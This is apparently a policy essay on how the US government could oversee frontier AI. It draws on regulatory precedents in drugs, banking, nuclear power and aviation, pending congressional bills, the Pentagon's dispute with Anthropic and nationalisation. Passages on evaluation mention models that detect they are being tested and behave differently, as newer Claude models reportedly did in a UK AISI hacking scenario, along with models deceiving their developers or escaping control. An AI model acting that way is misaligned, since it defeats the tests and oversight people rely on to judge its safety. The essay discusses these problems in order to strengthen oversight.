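NIST still relied on outside expertise after the success of AES. In 2006 it included a method called Dual_EC_DRBG in a standard for generating the random numbers used in encryption keys. Cryptographers had already raised concerns about the method's security. In 2013 news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, led many to conclude that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST advised people to stop using the method.

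NIST asked its outside advisory board to investigate, and the board recruited a panel of experts that included Ron Rivest, co-inventor of the best-known public-key system. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reported that NIST had ignored the warnings partly because it trusted the NSA too much and lacked its own experts in some areas. The board urged NIST to hire more cryptographers. According to NIST, the board said the agency could seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted".

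Bell had given Kennedy much the same warning 52 years earlier. NIST's adviser was another part of the government but still had its own interests, so public ownership of the expertise had not protected NIST. CAISI relies on Scale AI and the developers in a similar way, and it will need enough specialists of its own to notice when either is misleading it.

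## Precedents in which the state inspected firms or compelled disclosure

Regulators of drugs or banks can't wait for firms to bring them questions, as the NACA could with aircraft makers, because a firm with something to hide won't invite scrutiny. The US government has therefore used the law to oversee several industries where firms know their products much better than officials do. Drug companies must run experiments and hand over the results, banks and nuclear plants must let inspectors in, and aircraft makers check much of their own work under government supervision.

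### Drug companies have to produce the evidence

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never knows a new drug as well as the company that made it, so it requires an experiment whose results outsiders can judge.

After testing a drug in cells and animals, the company sends the FDA its plan for trials in people, which it may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. In early trials, researchers look for a tolerable dose and signs that the drug works. In the main trials, which often involve thousands of patients, they randomly assign each patient to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. This makes the groups alike in other respects, so the drug is the likely cause of any large difference in their outcomes.

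The company usually discusses the design of the main trials with the FDA beforehand, and it has to specify which outcome will count as success. Otherwise it could measure twenty outcomes and report the one that looked best. It then submits its results, including individual patients' records, and the agency's doctors and statisticians do their own analyses. Inspectors visit some of the clinics to check that the records match real patients.

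Since 1938, Congress has required companies to show that new drugs are safe, and since 1962, that they work. In Jin and colleagues' disclosure experiment, senders profited from withholding information because receivers guessed too generously about what was missing. The FDA does not have to guess, because a company can't sell a drug without producing the evidence.

This lets the agency prevent harm it does not foresee. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had been able to turn the application down before she knew about the defects because the company had not shown that the drug was safe.

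The FDA had good data on Vioxx too, but was slow to act on it. Merck began selling the painkiller in 1999, then compared it with an older drug, naproxen, in a trial of about 8,000 patients. The published article, in November 2000, counted 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen. The data Merck gave the FDA showed 20 on Vioxx. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA could not simply order a new warning, and its negotiations with Merck over the label lasted until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial also found a risk to the heart. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order new warnings and further studies of drugs already on the market.

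All this takes thousands of staff, and company fees have paid for many of them since 1992. An application with clinical data now costs a company more than $4 million, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fees come with performance targets that the agency negotiates with the industry every five years, so critics worry that reviewers may be working for the industry.

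Unlike any company, the FDA's staff also see the data from every applicant, including those whose drugs failed, so they can recognise a problem that a rival's drug had ten years earlier.

### Examiners inside the banks

A bank changes every day, so regulators must keep inspecting it after they approve it. At the largest American banks, teams of examiners work all year, often in the bank's offices. They read board papers, loan files and internal risk models, and the law lets them demand other records and question the bank's officers under oath. When they find a weakness, they send the bank a formal finding and expect it to fix the problem by a deadline. They also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on areas such as capital, management and liquidity (its ability to pay out cash at short notice). If the bank does not improve, the regulator can issue orders, impose fines or remove executives.

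The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of several federal bank regulators, had roughly 3,500 employees in 2023 and spent more than $1 billion a year, nearly all of it from fees on banks. Bank examiners' ratings and findings are secret, which allows a bank to be candid with them without alarming its depositors, but the public can rarely judge the examiners until a bank fails.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Its assets had tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, mainly because technology companies deposited large sums that federal insurance did not cover. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day.

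The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank together with California's state regulator, published a review of its own conduct that April under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review found that examiners had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. But they had found many problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings, about three times the average for similar banks, including six on liquidity from November 2021. In three successive annual examinations, examiners had also noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk but issued no formal finding. In August 2022 they lowered its rating for management and started drafting an agreement that would commit it to fixing its problems, but they had not finished the draft when the bank failed seven months later.

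Staff told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr partly blamed policies that predated his appointment, an explanation that suited him. But GAO, in a separate review that month, also found that regulators had identified the bank's problems and failed to escalate them.

Working inside a firm can make examiners less willing to challenge it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors.

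Government evaluators inside an AI company would face similar pressures and have less to support their concerns. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank could point to accounting rules and the bank's own failed stress tests. An evaluator who suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test has no comparable rule to cite, and would find it much harder to satisfy a superior who wanted more proof.

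### Private reactors and public inspectors

After Congress allowed private reactors in 1954, companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse designed them and utilities ran them. Industry soon knew more than the government about how individual plants worked. But the Atomic Energy Commission kept its laboratories, which could still discover things about commercial reactors that the industry had not.

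A reactor core stays hot after the chain reaction stops, so every plant has an emergency system to flood the core with water if a pipe breaks. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tested such a system on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, an official history, reports that about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe. The tests showed that nobody had good evidence the real systems would work, although the model was too crude to prove they would fail. Some of the laboratories' own scientists expressed doubts at the long public hearings that followed, and the AEC tightened its rules at the end of 1973.

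The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, so Congress split the agency in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) got its own research office, which still pays national laboratories to run experiments and write computer models of accidents.

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s, and a site now normally has at least two. They walk round the plant, watch tests, read fault records and call in specialists when something puzzles them. NRC rules entitle them to the same access as regular employees and forbid the company to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can stay at a site for at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. The whole agency has about 2,800 staff and costs nearly $1 billion a year, and the companies it regulates pay most of this in fees.

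In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission, chaired by John Kemeny, found that a valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues that a repeat could damage the core, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island.

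Later that year the electricity companies set up an inspection body of their own, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the companies accepted this because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants.

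INPO still needed government backing. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then complained to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

AI developers could form a body like INPO, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But they would have more to lose by sharing what they know. Most electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and some of the knowledge that makes a model safer also makes it sell better.

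Inspectors with full rights of access can still fail to recognise a hazard. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. GAO found in a 2004 review that the NRC's inspectors had known of several warning signs, including rust and clogged filters, but did not understand what they meant. The NRC also considered the company a good operator, so its staff asked fewer questions. The company later admitted that employees had given the agency false information, but an inspector trained to recognise this kind of corrosion might have found it anyway.

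### Aircraft makers check their own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The agency and the manufacturer first agree which safety rules apply. The manufacturer then writes certification plans that set out how it will show that each system complies, through calculations, laboratory work or test flights. For many systems, the FAA authorises the manufacturer's own employees to check the results on its behalf.

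The FAA delegates certification work because it can't afford to do it all. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Delegates also tend to know the aircraft better than officials do. About 1,500 Boeing employees had delegated authority when the company developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

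The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The revised version relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

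Two MAX aircraft crashed in this way, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report, published in September 2020, that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay he judged would have been catastrophic. Four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In 2016, shortly after Boeing approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed did not know about the change.

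Pressure from the employer was part of the trouble. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded said they had felt undue pressure. But the FAA's own understanding had also fallen behind. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, reported in October 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. The agency had a legal right to every document, but nobody there knew enough about the software to ask for the right ones.

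The FAA was able to work out the danger after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came three months later. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and the FAA to approve each delegate.

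### The four regimes and the five criteria

| | Drugs | Banks | Nuclear plants | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise at the start | Companies know the drug, and the FDA knows how to judge a trial | Mostly with the banks | First with the state, then shared with industry | Mostly with manufacturers |
| Speed | About ten years for a drug | Normally months, but days in a crisis | Decades for a plant | Years for a design |
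| Legal right to see inside firms | All trial data before sale | Any record at any time | Unannounced access to the whole plant | Complete, but delegates do much of the looking |
| Special facilities or knowledge | Data from every applicant, including failures | Confidential records of competing banks | Experiments at the national laboratories | Accident records from every maker |
| Independence | Fees are due whatever the decision | Weakened by long contact | Inspectors move on after seven years | Delegates are on the maker's payroll |

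All four regulators had more legal access than any American tester of AI has now. They failed mostly because staff did not understand the information they could see, or understood it and did not act. Access is still the obvious place for Congress to start.

### Three proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ most over who inspects the companies.

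Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. This would close the gap that both the EU's law and Executive Order 14409 leave for internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. CAISSI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

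The bill is still a discussion draft. Two Democrats and a Republican published the outline on 19 November, and one of them, Don Beyer, said they are still asking experts for advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, evaluators would probably not move in before the summer of 2028.

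Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must before selling a new drug. The government has already been doing something similar informally. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider release. A licensing law would at least make officials follow published rules.

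In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and said that only legislation could require it of every company. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations rather than government staff.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on such verifiers and is the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan issued a summary of a revised version in November, without Obernolte's formal support. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years to retain a licensed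 verifier. The developer would have to show the verifier unredacted records and give it access to staff and systems, including those involved in the company's internal use of its models.

The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so the company could not edit it first. Each report would have to describe any significant limits on the verifier's access. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

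These are better terms than outside evaluators usually get, and verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's delegates, who worked for the company they were checking. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and might pick a lenient one. To discourage leniency, the July text would revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair. This would work best for faults that show up soon and do limited damage. It would help little with rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could earn fees for years before one happened.

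In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations called for stronger requirements. They argued that audits must be compulsory and independent, and that the government must set the safety standards. Without waiting for Congress, a new White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

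### Who decides what counts as a good test

Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, likes that the July version does not fix one testing method in law. Competing verifiers would improve their own methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of those whose work proved unsound. This is sensible in a young science, but it gives the government a harder job than it may appear to. Under the July text, an applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and an official must find every element of the plan adequate. The official would need to know more about testing AI than anyone in the government has yet shown.

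The standard is difficult to apply. Under the July text, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but it can estimate both from trial results. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the chance that a model will escape its developer's control.

A clinical trial works because a drug acts the same whether or not anyone is studying it, and because the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later. Both conditions can fail for AI models. A model may detect that it is being tested, as newer Claude models seemed to do when UK AISI replayed its hacking scenario, and people use models for tasks that no tester thought of.

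For some risks, AI can be tested in something close to a trial. To find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, researchers can randomly assign volunteers to work with or without it, then compare how well the two groups do on harmless versions of the necessary steps. This measures misuse by people, and the result does not depend much on whether the model recognises the test. The trial can't show what a model would do if it were trying to deceive its developer.

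Regulators could also borrow part of the FDA's method before the science is settled. They could require a developer to register, before testing a model, which tests it will run and which results would stop the release, and then to hand over every result. This would stop the developer from dropping a test with embarrassing results or changing the threshold after seeing the score, though it would not fix a badly designed test.

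### What evaluators inside a company could understand

Even without better science, the SAFE AI Act's evaluators could learn a lot by being on site. They could see which models a company was using internally and whether it had done the testing it promised. They could read incident logs before anyone wrote a summary, and ask engineers what worried them. Much of this is simple fact that a competent person with an employee's access could establish. Their presence would leave companies far less room for hidden action.

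Interpreting the facts would be harder. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could only narrow the company's speed-up to between 1.3 and 3 times. If CAISSI used its powers under the SAFE AI Act to forbid a company from improving its models more than twice as fast as before, an evaluator with a range that wide could not tell whether the company was complying. The bill would also allow limits on inputs, and a limit on computing power would be much easier to enforce.

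Evaluators on their own would probably end up checking procedure, as the Bell Report warned that officials do when they can't judge the substance. They could confirm that the company ran its deception test and that the model passed, without knowing whether the test detects deception. The NRC's inspectors could send such a question to the agency's research office, which could ask a national laboratory to run an experiment. AI evaluators would need similar support. A laboratory could train a downloadable model to deceive and see whether the company's test caught it. It could also compare findings from all the companies, which an evaluator based at one of them could not do.

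The proposed National AI Laboratory would give the evaluators the understanding they lack and gain access to companies through them. The evaluators could also return to the laboratory between postings. Those who spent several years at one company without doing their own research would lose touch with the field, and the company would be the most obvious place to look for their next job.

CAISSI could not pay for this now. At the Software Engineering Institute's average of $186,000 per employee, ten evaluators at each of six companies would cost about $11 million a year, excluding the cost of building laboratories. That is more than the centre's whole budget. Fees could cover the cost, as they do for drugs, banks and reactors. A fee of 0.1 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 would raise $50 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act charges developers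 a fee, but only to cover the cost of keeping a register of them.

The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act would at least give the government time to prepare. A new FFRDC takes about as long to set up, so if Commerce began on both at once, a laboratory could start work just as the evaluators arrived.

The evaluators could instead work at existing laboratories. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before their release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already has secure sites, large computers and scientists, so it could start much sooner than a new institution. But it also promotes AI through the Genesis Mission, using tools donated by developers whose models it would test. Congress broke up the AEC over a similar conflict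 between promoting a technology and regulating it.

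## Whether the state could take ownership of AI expertise

The bills before Congress would all leave frontier AI privately owned. But private ownership depends on law, which Congress can change, as it did for fissionable material in 1946. If a national laboratory for AI would be weak because companies own the expertise, Congress could try to make the state the owner.

### Six forms of control

Outright nationalisation is the most forceful of several options. The table lists them from the weakest to the strongest.

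| Form | What the state gets | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting order | Information the company already has | AI developers, 2023 |
| Compelled contract | Goods or services ahead of other customers | Ventilators, 2020 |
| Compulsory licence | Use of an invention for a fee | Civilian nuclear patents, 1946 |
| Public shareholding | Part of the profits, sometimes with votes or vetoes | Intel, 2025 |
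| Government-owned, contractor-operated site | The plant, with company staff still running it | Synthetic rubber, 1942 |
| Full nationalisation | The whole business | Tennessee Electric Power, 1939 |

A compulsory licence would achieve little in AI. Federal law already lets the government use any patented invention without permission if it pays the owner reasonable compensation, but AI companies protect their training methods mainly by keeping them secret. Congress could order them to reveal the methods, but the government might have to pay for that too, because the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution.

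State shareholding in AI companies has become more likely. The US government took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, without a seat on the board. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that in June 2026 President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. A stake like the one in Intel would give the Treasury some of an AI company's profits, but it would not entitle a public laboratory to read the company's training records.

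### What the Defense Production Act allows

Officials who want to compel a company usually turn to the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War and must renew periodically. The president can use it to make a company fill defence orders before its other orders, to finance new factories, and to demand information about industries that matter to national defence. jhallard notes that officials have mostly used the Act for physical goods, from aluminium and titanium in the 1950s to medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

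President Biden used the government's power to demand information from AI developers in October 2023. His executive order required them to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finished the rule.

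Critics argued that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for defence, not to regulate the safety of a commercial product. No court settled the question. For a public laboratory, this was probably the most useful power in the Act, because it covered unreleased models and test results at little cost. But it depended on a presidential order, so the next president could quickly cancel it.

Using the Act to compel a contract for an AI model is more doubtful. The regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or if the order is for something it does not supply. An AI company could argue that its limits on use are regular terms. If its model is trained to refuse certain requests, the company could also argue that a version without the refusals is a product it has never made. jhallard doubts that officials could even specify such a product,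 since nobody fully understands how a model's intelligence and its trained values affect each other.

Even on the broadest reading, a priority order would only put the government ahead of other customers. The 1950 Act originally also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

### The steel seizure

In April 1952, a year before the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapsed, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Truman relied on his general powers as president because his lawyers considered the Act's procedure for requisitioning property "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Sawyer left the companies' presidents in charge and told them to run the mills for the government.

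The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in June, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the steel mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to Truman. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies in labour disputes and decided against it. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

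A president acting alone would therefore find it very hard to take over an AI company. Congress could authorise a takeover. According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI far more capable than people.

The steel case is a poor guide to what would happen after the state took over an AI company. The steelworkers' dispute was with the companies, and their union called off the strike when the government stepped in. Staff at an AI company might be much less willing to change employers.

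### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious American attempt to dictate terms to an AI company began as a contract dispute. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

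Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other companies had raised no such concerns and that no supplier would have a veto over the military. The Pentagon also feared that a model with too many limits could stop working during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the Pentagon on this point, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system they depend on.

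On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Conscription would have been legally easier here than in jhallard's hypothetical. Anthropic's two bans existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them, so the Pentagon did not need a new model. But Hegseth did not use the Act, and its reach remains untested.

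Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and in the same post told the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built the nuclear-content classifier with Anthropic, sent the company stop-work orders. A public body can lose access to private expertise through its own government's decisions as well as the company's.

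#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that the company could not see, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin set aside the first designation and blocked Trump's order, but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

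Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, which relied on the steel seizure case, finding that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his powers by telling agencies what not to buy. The precedent limits the government's power to seize a company's property, but it gives the company little protection if the government stops buying from it.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that this includes a developer that trains limits into its model for good reasons. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote switch. Katsas answered that the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber" and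 would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop saboteurs, not honest contractors who enforce limits they have openly stated. She warned that the next supplier would have to obey the Pentagon or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case.

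Whatever the statute means, Katsas was right that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. The Pentagon already had a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not access, which is most of what it would gain by seizing the weights, but it still needed the company to build the next version.

The state's ignorance of how the model works also helped its case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and she and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability could justify treating it as a risk. A public laboratory able to examine models would at least let officials base such a decision on evidence rather than distrust.

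#### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon got the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved to other models (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, later than planned because so many systems contained it, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Palantir, whose Maven intelligence system had run on Claude, says the change did not affect operations, though a supplier would be unlikely to report disruption.

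Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because several other companies made models good enough for its purposes.

It would have been much weaker if one company had been clearly ahead. In April, while government lawyers were defending the ban, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with unusual hacking skills. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

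### What a seizure would transfer

If Congress did authorise the government to take over a frontier company, officials would get its model weights, including those of unreleased models, along with its code, training records, customer data and contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines, so taking over either company would bring the government few of them. It would have to keep paying the machines' owners or seize the owners' data centres too.

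If the state took over an AI company, staff could resign. In jhallard's imagined takeover, the government first forces a company to retrain a model without its refusals. The company complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on safety, since they object most to the retraining and can afford to leave. Investors then worry that the government may take the company's technology, so raising money gets harder. The government props up the company and introduces security clearances that divide the staff, but the company it ends up controlling is no longer at the frontier.

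Events have partly tested the opening of jhallard's story, and Anthropic did better than jhallard expected. The government publicly threatened the company, yet investors bought its shares in November in the largest flotation on record. However, an injunction had stopped most of the government's measures within weeks. Evidence that the government did not rebut indicated that Anthropic stood to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 without the injunction. The government also did not make Anthropic's staff build anything they objected to, whereas in jhallard's story people leave because they are made to do so.

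The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government has far more power over its companies than the US government does, but steers them through licences, procurement and access to computers rather than taking them over. A nationalised developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind. If that risk deters a government that faces few legal limits, American law is not the main obstacle to nationalisation.

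Revenue would also be hard to transfer. OpenAI depends on customers and investors to cover its $50 billion computing bill for 2026. If the state took over such a company, it could keep selling chatbots to a billion people, but that would be very unusual for a public laboratory. If it stopped selling them, Congress would have to provide a similar sum every year.

Seizing an AI company would help the state evaluate AI more than build it. The state would get the training records, incident logs and unreleased models all at once, even if half the staff left. But an inspection law could give it the same material while the company kept funding its own research.

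### The price

The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and courts usually measure that compensation by market value. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November. Fortune put the shares about 45 per cent above their offer price on 4 December, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. That is more than 400 times the sum the government has announced for the Genesis Mission. A 10 per cent stake would cost about $220 billion at that valuation, compared with the $8.9 billion the government put into Intel.

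Buying one company would not give the state control of frontier AI, since its rivals would keep developing AI and could hire its staff. The state could not buy Google DeepMind without breaking up Google's parent company.

The price also includes profits that investors expect from future models. Those profits depend on staff staying and customers continuing to pay, so a government takeover could destroy much of the company's value. The government could not count on lowering the price by threatening a takeover first, because courts tend to disregard a fall in value caused by the government's own plan to take the property.

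### Synthetic rubber

The United States once combined state ownership with private expertise very quickly. In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations in South-East Asia that had supplied about 90 per cent of American rubber. The United States had made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, and the expertise belonged to competing oil, chemical and tyre companies.

In December 1941 Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tyre makers agreed with a government agency to share patents and technical information on synthetic rubber. They settled on a common recipe the following spring. The government paid about $700 million for some 51 plants, which the companies ran under contract. Production reached about 800,000 tons in 1945.

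The companies had strong reasons to cooperate, and none had to give up its staff. Tyre makers had nothing to sell without rubber, and Standard Oil was under pressure from an antitrust case, which it settled in March 1942 by agreeing to license its rubber patents for free during the war.

The synthetic rubber programme is the best historical argument for government-owned AI sites run by companies, but it had an easier task. Once chemists had agreed on a recipe, the plants could make the same product for years. Frontier developers change their methods constantly, and a company that shared its newest methods would give up its lead. The rubber pool was better at improving the standard product than at replacing it. Goodrich and Firestone made a close synthetic copy of natural rubber in the 1950s through private research outside the pool. In 1955 the government sold most of the plants to private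 companies.

An agreement to pool expertise might work for containing AI agents and protecting model weights, where companies gain little by keeping secrets. The Defense Production Act already lets companies make similar voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims.

### The argument over nationalisation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that the state will take charge. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would start a national project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups could not protect their model weights from foreign spies, and that no government would leave such a powerful military technology to them. He also thought that a chain of command answerable to elected leaders would be safer than a handful of chief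 executives. He did not insist on formal nationalisation, and suggested that the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed do.

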